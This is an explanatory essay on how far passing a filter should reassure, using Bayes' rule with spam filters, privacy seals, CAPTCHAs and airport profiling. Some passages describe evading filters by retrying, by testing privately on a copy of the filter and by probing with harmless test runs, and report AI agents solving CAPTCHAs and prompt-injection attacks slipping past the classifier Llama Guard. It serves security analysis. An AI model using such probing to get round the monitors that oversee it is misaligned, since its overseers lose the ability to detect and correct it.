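# When Passing a Safety Filter Becomes Evidence of an Attack

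## What does a filter's approval tell you when nobody is trying to beat it?

A filter is any procedure that approves some items and blocks or flags others. Spam filters sort email, malware scanners sort files, and AI companies run classifiers on users' requests. An attack is any item the filter is meant to stop, such as bulk advertising or a forged invoice, and every other item is honest. A pass is the filter's approval of an item.

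People usually assume that a message is probably safe to open if it passed the filter and reached their inbox. They are right if attackers ignore the filter, and we can use elementary probability to calculate exactly how much a pass should reassure them. Attackers who adapt to the filter can weaken that reassurance or even make a pass evidence of an attack, but we can only measure this effect by comparing it with the simple case where nobody adapts.

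### The basic rates

The base rate for a company's mail filter is the share of attacks among all messages that reach the filter. If one message in a thousand is a phishing attempt (a message that tries to trick the reader into giving up a password or opening something harmful), the base rate is 0.1%. The miss rate is the share of attacks that the filter passes. If one of 100 phishing messages reaches an inbox, the miss rate is 1%, and the remaining 99% is the catch rate. The false alarm rate is the share of honest messages that the filter blocks or flags, such as a real supplier's invoice that lands in the junk folder.

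The miss rate is the share of attacks that the filter approves, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest mail that it blocks. If the miss rate is 1%, the share of approved mail that is bad could be far lower or far higher than 1%, depending on the base rate, which is the share of all mail that is an attack.

Many filters compute a score and compare it with a threshold. A mail filter might score each message from 0 to 10 for suspicious features and block everything that scores 5 or above. Lowering the threshold to 4 catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate mail. Each threshold gives the filter its own miss rate and false alarm rate, and whoever sets it chooses based on how much harm each kind of error does. The testing organisation Virus Bulletin, for instance, ranks mail filters by their catch rate minus five times a weighted false alarm rate.

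In a May 2026 test reported in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, Răileanu and Luca (2026) sent the same stream of mail to eleven products for 16 days. Catch rates ran from 68.0% to 99.988%, and false alarm rates from zero to 3.31%. Nine products blocked none of the 1,177 legitimate messages (excluding newsletters), but a product that blocks 0.25% of legitimate mail in the long run would also block none in a sample that size about one time in twenty.

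### Bayes' rule in odds form

The worth of a pass depends on how often attacks pass compared with how often honest items pass. This is the likelihood ratio of a pass:

likelihood ratio of a pass = miss rate ÷ (1 − false alarm rate)

If a mail filter misses 1% of phishing messages and wrongly blocks 1% of honest ones, a phishing message's chance of passing is 1/99 of an honest message's (0.01 ÷ 0.99).

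Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence changes a probability, takes its simplest form in odds. The odds of attack are the number of attacks divided by the number of honest items, so a chance of 1 in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999. The rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out in general form, is then:

odds of attack after a pass = odds of attack before × likelihood ratio of a pass

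The number of attacks that get through is the original number of attacks times the miss rate. The number of honest items that get through is the original number of honest items times one minus the false alarm rate. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that an approved item is an attack, which equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds of attack, a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio above 1 raises them.

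Doctors call the same quantity the negative likelihood ratio, because for them a pass is a negative test result. The ratio is below 1 only when the catch rate is higher than the false alarm rate. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* (2019) gives its range as 0 to 1, which would mean that a negative result could never make disease more likely. That is reasonable to expect of a blood test, because nobody designs a disease to evade it.

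### A million items

Suppose a million items reach a filter and 1,000 of them are attacks. The filter approves 1% of the attacks and blocks 1% of the harmless items.

| | Attacks | Honest items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 10 | 989,010 | 989,020 |
| Blocked or flagged | 990 | 9,990 | 10,980 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

About 989,000 items pass the filter, and ten of them are attacks. A pass therefore lowers the chance that an item is an attack from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 98,900. The odds form gives the same answer in one step, because multiplying odds of 1 to 999 by 1/99 gives 1 to 98,901.

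The high share of honest items among those that pass is mostly due to the base rate. Of the passed items, 99.999% are honest, but if the filter had blocked nothing, 99.9% would still have been honest. The filter's approval multiplies the odds that an item is honest by 99. The *Bayes' Theorem* entry describes this as the difference between total evidence, meaning how probable a hypothesis is given everything known, and incremental evidence, meaning how much one new fact changes that probability.

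In the Virus Bulletin test, a pass could lower the odds of spam and still leave a message very likely to be spam. About 99% of the test's mail was spam, because the testers wanted many attacks to count and didn't need to imitate an inbox. The weakest product, the open-source filter Rspamd, passed roughly 31,270 spam messages and 1,138 legitimate ones, so 96.5% of what it passed was spam. A pass was still mildly reassuring, because it cut the odds of spam from about 83 to 1 to about 27 to 1, a likelihood ratio of roughly one third. In an inbox where one message in ten is spam, the same ratio would lower the chance that a passed message is spam to 3.5%. A pass from the strongest product, NoSpamProxy, divided the odds by about 8,000.

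If a filter blocks few honest items, its false alarm rate hardly affects how strong a pass is as evidence. In the million-item example, raising that rate from 1% to 10% changes the likelihood ratio of a pass only from 1/99 to 1/90. Doubling the miss rate doubles both that ratio and the number of attacks among the approved items.

### The same filter from the alarm side

The filter's flags in the example are usually wrong, unlike its approvals. It flags 10,980 items, and 9,990 of them are honest, so only about 9% of its flags are correct. This happens even though it catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags only 1% of honest items. Honest items outnumber attacks by 999 to 1, so 1% of the honest items is still about ten times as many as 99% of the attacks.

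*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) calculates how accurate the tools that courts use to predict violent re-arrest must be for at least half of their alarms to be right, and the same arithmetic applies to safety filters. The relevant ratio is now that of a flag, which is the catch rate divided by the false alarm rate. At a base rate of 1%, this ratio must be at least 99, which is exactly what the filter in the example achieves. At the example's base rate of 0.1%, it must be at least 999, so a filter that catches 99% of attacks needs a false alarm rate below about 0.1%.

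*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic statement of the problem in computer security. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions, so the base rate is 1 in 50,000.

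A detector that caught every intrusion and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would raise about one false alarm a day alongside two real ones, so 66% of its alarms would be right. With a more realistic catch rate of 70%, 58% would be right. If the false alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, which still looks excellent, there would be 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms would be right even with perfect detection. Axelsson drew on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills to argue that people lose faith in an alarm well before it is wrong that often. Several of the detectors he reviewed had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high for his scenario.

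Axelsson also calculated the chance that an event is innocent when the detector raises no alarm, and found nothing to worry about. Intrusions are so rare that almost every such event is innocent, whatever the catch rate. He called this "the base-rate fallacy in reverse". It also means that a high chance of innocence is poor evidence that the detector works. Using his numbers, with a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance that an event without an alarm is an intrusion is about 1 in 167,000. If the detector were unplugged, the chance would be 1 in 50,000, and 99.998% of events would still be innocent.

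The field has been slow to learn the lesson about alarms. More than two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that it still had no clear idea of how low a false alarm rate must be. Part of the trouble is that many researchers test detectors on data in which attacks and honest traffic are equally common. When *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) restored the natural proportions in one set of industrial network traffic, a standard score that combines the catch rate with the share of alarms that are correct fell to about a quarter of its previous value.

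Real base rates can be much lower than Axelsson's. Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, studied 370 million emails from a large US laboratory and started with fewer than ten known cases of spearphishing, or phishing aimed at specific people. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would have produced 370,000 false alarms. Their detector averaged fewer than ten alerts a day and found two successful attacks that the laboratory had not known about. A defender's recorded base rate therefore includes only known attacks, and the true rate may be higher.

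### The assumption behind the comfort

False alarms at least make themselves felt, because somebody has to deal with them. A missed attack sits among the approved items and looks like the rest. The miss rate therefore usually comes from a test: somebody collects known attacks, runs them through the filter and counts how many pass. The calculation for the million items then applies that figure to items that nobody has labelled. *The comfort of a pass rests on the assumption that the miss rate in testing is the miss rate in use.*

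The same step appears in work on AI models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimates how often users will meet each kind of harmful answer. It multiplies the miss rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model fails to refuse, by the base rate, which is the frequency of such requests in real conversations. This corrects the error of ignoring how common a request is, since a 1% miss rate produces more harmful answers for a common request than for a rare one. But the paper uses the benchmark's miss rate unchanged.

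A filter's miss rate varies even without an adversary who adapts. In Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025) for December, Coro Email Security missed 0.242% of spam. In the May 2026 test it missed 0.075% overall, but 0.27% of the spam from one supplier and 0.01% from another. Rspamd missed 32% of all spam but 45% of the messages with a link to a phishing or malware site. A miss rate is an average over a particular mixture of attacks, so a company that receives a different mixture has a different miss rate.

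In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) list this mismatch between collected data and real data first among ten common pitfalls. They examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of the ten in each. They think researchers cannot always remove the mismatch, because sampling from the true distribution of attacks is extremely difficult and sometimes impossible.

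The differences are larger when the kind of attack changes. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on two sets of violations. On a curated set, it missed 15% of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of honest items. On a set of attacks that plant instructions for AI agents to follow, it missed 46% and wrongly blocked 10%. By the odds rule, a pass divides the odds of attack by about six on the first set and about two on the second.

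Axelsson had already noted that detectors in a US military evaluation caught far fewer attacks of previously unknown kinds. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) measured the drop under controlled conditions. Zaro set four network intrusion detectors to a false alarm rate of 1%. The detectors caught between 99.9% and 100% of attacks from families in their training data. Zaro treats these figures as a ceiling, since near-identical traffic from one attack could appear in both the training and test data. He then retrained the detectors without one family, tested them on that family, and repeated this for each of six families. The average catch rate fell to 76.2% for the best detector and 22.8% for the worst.

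If the million-item example used that worst miss rate of 77.2% and nothing else changed, 772 attacks would pass instead of 10. A passed item would then have about a 1 in 1,280 chance of being an attack, compared with 1 in 1,000 before filtering. The detectors' training data just didn't include attacks of the left-out kind, and nobody had altered those attacks to get past the detectors.

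## When does a pass make an attack more likely rather than less?

A pass makes an attack more likely when attacks pass the filter more often than honest items do. Only then is the likelihood ratio of a pass above 1:

a pass raises the odds of attack when miss rate > 1 − false alarm rate

For a pass to make an attack more likely, the filter must block a larger share of honest items than of attacks. Such a case is called a reversal. Whether it occurs does not depend on how common attacks are.

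Even the weak filters described so far are far from the point where a pass makes an attack more likely. Zaro's worst detector missed 77.2% of attacks from an unfamiliar family, but it blocked only 1% of honest traffic, so it would have to miss more than 99% of attacks before a pass became evidence of one. A filter that is merely bad moves towards a ratio of 1, because a filter that ignored its input would block attacks and honest items equally often. The ratio goes above 1 only if attacks pass more often than honest items do.

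Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derived the same condition for the seals of approval that websites display. A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites obtain it more often than untrustworthy ones. He also proved that the condition can be checked by comparing the share of bad items among those that passed with the share among those that did not. The base rate is a weighted average of these two shares, so if one is above it, the other must be below. In a reversal, the items that did not pass are therefore safer on average than those that did.

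### How strong the evidence can get

The miss rate cannot exceed 100%, and this puts a limit on how much a pass can ever count against an item:

largest possible likelihood ratio of a pass = 1 ÷ (1 − false alarm rate)

The denominator of the ratio is the honest pass rate. A mail filter that blocks 0.05% of honest messages passes 99.95% of them, so its ratio cannot exceed 1.0005. If every attack got through, a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would rise to about 1 in 999.5 among the approved messages. The filter in the million-item example blocks 1% of honest items, so its ratio could reach 1.01.

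For filters of this kind, a reversal would be too small for anyone to notice. Attackers can do almost all of their damage by raising the ratio, the factor by which a pass multiplies the odds of an attack, to 1. A rise from 1/99 to 1 removes a 99-fold reduction in those odds, while a further rise to 1.01 increases them by only 1%.

The limit is much higher when few honest items pass. If one honest website in 500 holds a certificate, the ratio could be as high as 500. The same applies to program signatures and authenticated sender addresses, as long as few honest parties use them. The limit drops to 2 once half of the honest parties hold the certificate, and to 1.11 at nine in ten. How far the ratio falls below the limit depends on the share of attackers who obtain the certificate. If one attacker in 5,000 had it, compared with one honest site in 500, the ratio would be one tenth and the certificate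 would be good evidence of honesty.

### Nine hundred naive attackers and a hundred adaptive ones

The 1% miss rate in the million-item example came from a test on known attacks. A naive attacker sends attacks like those in the test, whatever the filter does. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the filter, for example by rewording a message until it gets through. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 attacks are naive and pass 1% of the time, 100 are adaptive and pass 99% of the time, and the false alarm rate stays at 1%.

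| | Naive attacks | Adaptive attacks | Honest items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 9 | 99 | 989,010 |
| Blocked or flagged | 891 | 1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 999,000 |

Adaptive attacks are only 10% of all attacks, but they are 99 of the 108 that pass, or 92%. The odds rule gives the size of this rise, which is called enrichment. The odds that an attack is adaptive start at 1 to 9. An adaptive attack is 99 times as likely to pass as a naive one, so the odds among attacks that pass are 99 to 9, or 11 to 1.

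The overall miss rate is now 10.8%. An approved item has about a 1 in 9,160 chance of being an attack, which is eleven times the 1 in 98,900 expected from the test results but still far below the 1 in 1,000 chance before filtering. A pass divides the odds of attack by about nine, rather than the expected 99.

Showing that a pass makes an attack more likely requires comparing the pass rate of attacks with that of honest items, so a collection of attacks cannot establish it, however large the collection is. An analyst who studied the 108 successful attacks would find evasion in nearly all of them, but this would not make a pass suspicious, because the 989,010 honest items also got past the filter. Enrichment compares attacks only with other attacks. Whether a pass reassures less than the test results suggest is a separate question, which requires comparing the miss rate in use with the miss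 rate in testing.

The three effects also grow at very different speeds as more attackers adapt:

| Adaptive share of all attacks | Attacks that pass | Adaptive share of those | Chance that a passed item is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0% | 1 in 98,900 |
| 1% | about 20 | 50% | 1 in 49,950 |
| 10% | 108 | 92% | 1 in 9,160 |
| 50% | 500 | 99% | 1 in 1,980 |
| 100% | 990 | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

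Ten adaptive attackers among a thousand are enough to account for half of the attacks that get through. Yet even when every attacker adapts, the chance of attack only returns to the base rate, because these attackers pass 99% of the time and so do honest items. A mixture of attackers produces a reversal only if the adaptive ones pass more often than honest items, and only if there are enough of them to make up for the naive ones. Setting the overall miss rate equal to the honest pass rate gives the share at which the reversal begins:

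adaptive share needed = (honest pass rate − naive pass rate) ÷ (adaptive pass rate − naive pass rate)

Even if the adaptive attackers in the example passed every time, about 99% of all attacks would have to be adaptive for a pass to make an attack more likely. The required share would be much lower for a filter that blocked half of all honest items. If naive attacks passed that filter 1% of the time and adaptive ones 99%, a pass would make an attack more likely once more than half of the attacks were adaptive. The best places to look for a measured reversal are therefore certificates that few honest parties hold and tests that many honest people fail.

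### A privacy seal

Edelman, an economist at Harvard Business School, found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe were more likely to be untrustworthy than sites without one. Many websites displayed the seal in the 2000s, when TRUSTe was the best-known of the organisations that certified sites' privacy practices. Here, the seal is the pass and an untrustworthy site is the attack. Sites without the seal count as not having passed, although nearly all of them had probably never applied.

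To find out which sites deserved trust, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, whose automated systems visited websites, typed a fresh email address into each web form and counted the messages that followed. They also installed every program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. His sample was about half a million of the most visited sites, according to a large US internet provider. He ran the same comparison for BBBOnline, a rival seal connected with the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that handles complaints about businesses.

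| | Untrustworthy | Trustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 50 | 874 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 13,148 | 515,309 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnline seal | 3 | 284 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnline seal | 13,196 | 515,898 | 2.5% |

About 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites carried the TRUSTe seal, against 0.17% of the trustworthy ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. The estimate rests on only 50 untrustworthy sites with the seal, so sampling uncertainty gives a range of roughly 1.7 to 3.0, all of it above 1. Because so few trustworthy sites held the seal, the ratio could have been as high as about 590, far above the measured value. Of the sites with the seal, 94.6% were trustworthy, against 97.5% of the rest. A visitor who saw the seal should have been somewhat more careful, but had no reason to assume the site was untrustworthy.

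The sites that sought a seal may have differed from other sites to begin with. Edelman tested this with probit regressions, which estimate how several factors together affect a yes-or-no outcome. Sites with the seal were still less trustworthy after he controlled for traffic and for whether the address ended in .com or .org. A harder objection is that TRUSTe's members ran complicated sites, which have more ways to fail an automated test. Edelman repeated the analysis on sites that offered downloads or had email sign-up forms. The seal's coefficient shrank from −0.356 to −0.187 but stayed statistically significant. At the regression's baseline, about 7% of sites with the seal would be untrustworthy, against 5% of those without it, a ratio of about 1.5. The type of site therefore explained a good part of the raw difference, but sites with the seal remained somewhat less trustworthy.

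TRUSTe responded in September 2006 to an early version of the study that Edelman had posted. TRUSTe (2006) wrote that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. It also argued that SiteAdvisor tended to wrongly call sites untrustworthy, whereas an accreditation programme would err the other way. SiteAdvisor's bias would lower the scores of sites with and without the seal, so it could explain the gap between them only if SiteAdvisor made more such errors about certified sites. The most obvious reason it might is that certified sites could be more complex, and the comparison among complex sites addresses that.

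TRUSTe also disputed the four certified sites that Edelman had named as examples. It wrote that two had left the programme and that a third, FunWebProducts, had never held a seal and was on the member list because of a database error. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the two departed members had held its certificate for over 13 months, and that the list also included at least six near-identical sister sites of FunWebProducts. The error matters for the count because he took his data from TRUSTe's lists. But if all seven sites were among the 50 and none belonged there, the ratio would still be about 1.9.

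TRUSTe refused 12% of applicants, yet its seal was still evidence against a site. At that refusal rate, the 924 certified sites in the sample would have come from about 1,050 applicants, with 126 refusals. If all 126 were untrustworthy, the assumption most favourable to TRUSTe, its reviewers would have caught 72% of the bad applicants and refused no good ones. The seal would still have had a ratio of 2.2, because untrustworthy sites would have applied about eight times as often as trustworthy ones. If instead all the refused sites were good, untrustworthy sites must still have applied about twice as often. *On either assumption, who applied matters more than how well TRUSTe checked them.* Economists call this adverse selection, where the parties with the most to hide are the keenest to take up an offer and the side making the offer cannot tell them apart from the rest.

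Edelman also thought the checking was weak. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own statements about their practices, earned up to $7,999 a year from each member, and had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. Its rules didn't restrict bundled spyware or the volume of email a site could send, so some of the sites that failed SiteAdvisor's tests may have kept every promise they made to TRUSTe. This is a fair defence of TRUSTe's reviewers, but it doesn't help shoppers who take the seal as a general sign of safety.

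BBBOnline had stricter requirements. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen rules. Its seal had a likelihood ratio of about 0.4, which makes it mild evidence that a site was trustworthy. Edelman took this as evidence that stricter checks work, but the result rests on only three untrustworthy sites with the seal, compared with about seven expected if the seal were uninformative. None of his regression estimates for BBBOnline reached statistical significance. The data are consistent with any ratio from about 0.1 to 1.3, though they make a reversal as large as TRUSTe's unlikely. Stricter checks also led to a backlog and few members. BBBOnline reported only 631 certificates in all and later closed the programme to new applicants.

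Edelman also traced TRUSTe's membership back through archived lists. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measurements. The untrustworthy share was 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. These lists include members outside the sample of popular sites, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 5.4%. Edelman had predicted such a rise, assuming that consumers learn slowly. Good early members give a seal its reputation, and worse sites can profit from it until the public notices. He had no record of the sites' earlier behavior and assumed it had not changed, so the trend is weaker evidence than the comparison of sites in 2006.

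### Tests that honest people fail

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots (automated programs). Visitors might have to type distorted letters, pick out the pictures that contain a bus, or tick a box while the site tracks their mouse movements. A human visitor is the honest item, a bot is the attack, and solving the puzzle is the pass. People often get these puzzles wrong, so the honest pass rate is low for a filter, which leaves room for the ratio of the bot pass rate to the human pass rate to be well above 1.

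Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, measured how well people do on the CAPTCHAs that real websites use. They checked 200 popular sites to find the common types, then paid 1,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to solve ten CAPTCHAs each. Half of the participants knew the study was about CAPTCHAs, and the other half encountered them while filling in account forms. The researchers then compared the human results with the success rates that earlier papers had reported for bots. Dividing the bots' accuracy by the people's gives the likelihood ratio of a pass.

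| Type of CAPTCHA | People | Bots | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA, tick box | 71–85% | 100% | 1.18–1.41 |
| reCAPTCHA, pictures | 81% | 85% | 1.05 |
| hCaptcha, pictures | 71–81% | 98% | 1.21–1.38 |
| Distorted text | 50–84% | 99.8% | 1.19–2.00 |

Every ratio is above 1. If half of a site's visitors were bots, and bots and people performed as they did in the hardest hCaptcha setting, about 58% of the visitors who solved the puzzle would be bots. Bots were also generally faster. On Geetest's sliding puzzle, which had no human accuracy figure, bots took about 5 seconds and people about 29.

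Searles and colleagues had no answer key for the distorted text, so they counted how often people who saw the same image typed the same thing. When they ignored capital letters, agreement rose to between 73% and 93%, which would lower the ratio to between 1.07 and 1.37. For the tick box, 71% and 85% are the shares of participants whom Google let through without showing them pictures at the hard and easy settings. The others were shown pictures and had another chance to prove they were human.

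Second chances raise the honest pass rate and so lower the limit. Suppose people solve a puzzle 71% of the time and bots 98%. If everyone gets two independent tries, about 92% of people and nearly all bots pass, and the ratio of the bots' pass rate to people's drops from 1.38 to 1.09. Giving up has the opposite effect, because on a real site a person who gives up has not passed. In a follow-up study, 174 of 574 participants gave up before the end.

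The bot figures are less reliable than the human ones because they come from several other studies, which tested different puzzles at different times. The 99.8% for distorted text dates from about 2014, while the text puzzles in the human study came from three Chinese websites. Researchers also tend to publish attacks that work, so these figures describe good bots, whereas a website's ratio depends on the average bot that visits it. If simple scripts never solve hCaptcha and good solvers succeed 98% of the time, good solvers must make up between 72% and 83% of all bots before a pass becomes evidence of a bot. For reCAPTCHA's pictures, the figure is about 95%. Searles and colleagues therefore showed that capable attackers could cause this reversal, but not that it was happening on a typical website.

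Researchers built the bots in those earlier papers to break particular puzzles. General AI models, operating a web page as a person would, did much worse at first. In 2025 the best of them solved 40% of the puzzles in the *Open CaptchaWorld* benchmark, while people solved 93.3%. In Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from the same year, solved 60% of Google's reCAPTCHA challenges.

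The results from 2026 depend heavily on the puzzle. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave two kinds of picture puzzle to 97 people and three AI models through the same interface. They found no significant difference in performance between the people and the models (p = 0.77), which suggests a ratio near 1, though a sample of that size could hide a modest gap. Most of the authors work for a company that sells ways of telling people from bots, and their main finding was that people and models click in different patterns even when they score the same.

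People still do better than AI agents on other puzzles. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested 4,000 puzzles of 20 types in *CaptchaArena*. Two human annotators solved 94.1% of them, three commercial models solved between 49% and 69%, and a small model that the researchers had trained on such puzzles solved 71.7%. The ratio for the best of these agents is 0.76, so a pass would still be slightly reassuring. However, none of the three commercial models was its maker's strongest by then. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) uses puzzles designed around things that AI agents find hard. These puzzles stopped every agent tested, while people solved 98.8% of them.

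Websites can also check how a visitor solves the puzzle, for instance whether the mouse moves the way a person would move it. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of ordinary puzzles. On the types that also had a behaviour check, its success fell from 88% to 24%, and the best agent reached 45%. By October, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 80% of the time on a similar set (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026, *Correct Answers, Closed Gates*). That is close to the 81% of people who solved reCAPTCHA's pictures in 2023, but the puzzles are different and people may do better on these.

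Stories about single models differ on whether AI can solve CAPTCHAs. Schneier's *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026) relays an account from an Anthropic security report of a powerful Claude model that hesitated over a simple odd-one-out puzzle until time ran out. In the same month, GPT-6 cleared all 48 levels of a web game that parodies CAPTCHAs, according to 爱范儿's *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026). Neither story gives a pass rate.

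Attackers can pay commercial services to solve CAPTCHAs, partly with human workers, so they don't need a clever model. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these services on websites they had built. Against defences that set a puzzle, the services' success rate was mostly 100%. A miss rate of 100% puts the ratio at its upper limit, which is 1 divided by the share of people who pass. If people did as well as in the 2023 study, the limit would be about 1.2 for reCAPTCHA's pictures and 1.4 for the hard version of hCaptcha.

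The same services succeeded only 23% of the time on average against reCAPTCHA v3, which shows no puzzle and gives each visitor a risk score in the background. A pass therefore lowers the odds that a visitor is using such a service as long as more than 23% of people pass. That condition should hold, because a website would soon drop a filter that turned away three quarters of its customers. Ousat and colleagues found reCAPTCHA v3 on two thirds of the sites where they detected any of the four main defences. The success rate of attacks could rise above 23%, since they also got AI agents to pass reCAPTCHA v3 after it had at first rejected them, without retraining the models.

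## How do attackers come to pass more often than honest users?

Attackers can match or exceed the honest pass rate in four ways, each of which works only under certain conditions. They can keep trying until something gets through. They can search the people or files they have for one that the filter already approves. They can copy whatever the filter treats as a sign of honesty. Finally, the pass rate of attacks rises when attackers who keep failing give up, even if those who remain get no better.

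### Trying again

Suppose a filter catches 98% of attacks, so each try has a 2% chance of passing. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one says nothing about the next, then:

chance of at least one pass in n tries = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

If a filter has a 98% chance of catching each attempt, an attacker's chance of getting at least one through is 18% after 10 tries, 51% after 35 and 87% after 100. After about 228 tries it exceeds 99%, which is the pass rate for honest users when the filter wrongly blocks 1% of their items. The number of tries needed to match honest users is the logarithm of this false alarm rate divided by the logarithm of the catch rate. Attackers therefore overtake honest users sooner when the filter blocks more honest items. If it blocked half of them, 35 tries would be enough.

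These figures count attackers, but a filter evaluates one message at a time. Suppose 1,000 attackers each send messages until one passes or they have made 228 tries. They send about 49,500 messages, and 990 get through. Each message has only a 2% chance of passing, so passing reduces the odds that a message is an attack by a factor of about 50. But the attackers also send about 50 times as many messages as they would if each sent only one. If 999,000 honest messages arrive as well, the chance that an approved message is an attack is 1 in 1,000, the same as if each attacker had sent one message and there had been no filter.

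Attackers pass even more often if they can test privately on a copy of the filter, as malware authors do with paid testing services. They then send the real filter only the version that worked, so nearly every attack that reaches it passes.

Retrying may not help an attacker if the tries are not independent. A filter that always returns the same result for the same file will keep blocking a file it has blocked once, so the attacker has to change something that affects the result. Suppose the filter always catches the method used by half of all attackers, while the others pass on 4% of tries. The average is still 2% per try, but at most half of the attackers will ever get through, however many times they try.

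The defender can also track blocked tries. An attacker with a 2% chance of passing on each try fails 49 times on average before the first success. If the defender closes an account after five blocked messages in a row, the attacker's chance of getting anything through from that account falls to 9.6%, and hardly any honest users will reach the limit. This protection is weak if attackers can easily open new accounts.

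### Choosing whom to send

A group can avoid leaving an incriminating trail by testing the filter with harmless items. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002), a paper for an MIT course, described how terrorists could do this to CAPS, the passenger profiling system that the Federal Aviation Administration deployed at American airports in 1999. CAPS compared data about each passenger with a secret profile of likely terrorists. It selected the highest-scoring few per cent on each flight for extra security checks, along with some passengers chosen at random. Here, passing the filter means not being selected.

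The profile was secret, but passengers could tell whether the system had selected them, because somebody unpacked their bags or took them aside. The group therefore sends a member on an ordinary flight, unarmed and intending no harm. If the system selects that member, the group tries another. Once a member has taken several flights without being selected, the group sends that person on the real attack. The test flights carry little risk, since a search would find nothing.

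Chakrabarti and Strauss compared this system with purely random selection at an airport that can search 8% of its passengers thoroughly. They assumed, using values they described as arbitrary, that a thorough search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time and basic screening 25% of the time. If staff choose the 8% at random, they catch 29% of attackers. If they use the profile to choose 6% and choose the other 2% at random, an attacker whom the profile never flags has only a 2% chance of a thorough search, and staff catch 26% of such attackers.

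Testing reduces the catch rate by much more than the gap of three percentage points. If the profile picked half of the attackers who had not tested it, staff would catch 51% of them. Testing would lower that rate by 25 points, and only the last three of those points would make the profile worse than random selection. The likelihood ratio of a pass would rise from about 0.52 to 1.07, because 98% of the attackers who had tested the profile would pass, compared with about 92% of honest passengers. A pass would therefore change from evidence against an attack to slight evidence of one.

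Chakrabarti and Strauss ran a simulation to estimate how many test flights a group would need. The real threat scores were confidential, so they tried several bell-shaped distributions. In some, terrorists averaged 50 points out of 100 and other passengers 30. In others, meant to represent a very accurate profile, the averages were 70 and 20. They simulated 7,000 attacks for each distribution and each number of test flights. When the group required a member to complete four flights without being selected before attacking, profiling did worse than random selection. With six flights, the threat scores were useless for catching the attacker. A more accurate profile made little difference, because the group could test more members until one passed.

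That result depends on an unlimited supply of members whom the system scores independently. Martonosi and Barnett questioned this assumption in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* (2006). If the profile has a 60% chance of picking each member independently, a group of five has a 92% chance of including someone it does not pick. If the system can tell that the members belong together and scores them all alike, that chance is only 40%, whatever the group's size.

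Martonosi and Barnett also objected that the argument ignores deterrence. They imagined a lone terrorist who will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25%. The profile has a 60% chance of picking him for a thorough search, which would stop him 85% of the time. Otherwise he gets basic screening, which would stop him 20% of the time. No one is searched at random. Without a test flight, his chance of success is 41%, so he attacks. If he takes a test flight and learns that the profile picks him, he gives up, because his chance of success would be only 15%. If it doesn't pick him, he attacks with an 80% chance of success. The test flight therefore lowers his overall chance of success to 32%.

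The test flight makes a successful attack less likely in this example, but it makes a pass less reassuring. Without it, the attacker passes the profile 40% of the time, whereas with it he passes every time he attacks, because he stays home if the profile flags him on the test flight. The benefit to the defender disappears if the attacker has even one independent partner. The two have a 64% chance of finding that the profile ignores at least one of them, which raises their chance of success to 51%.

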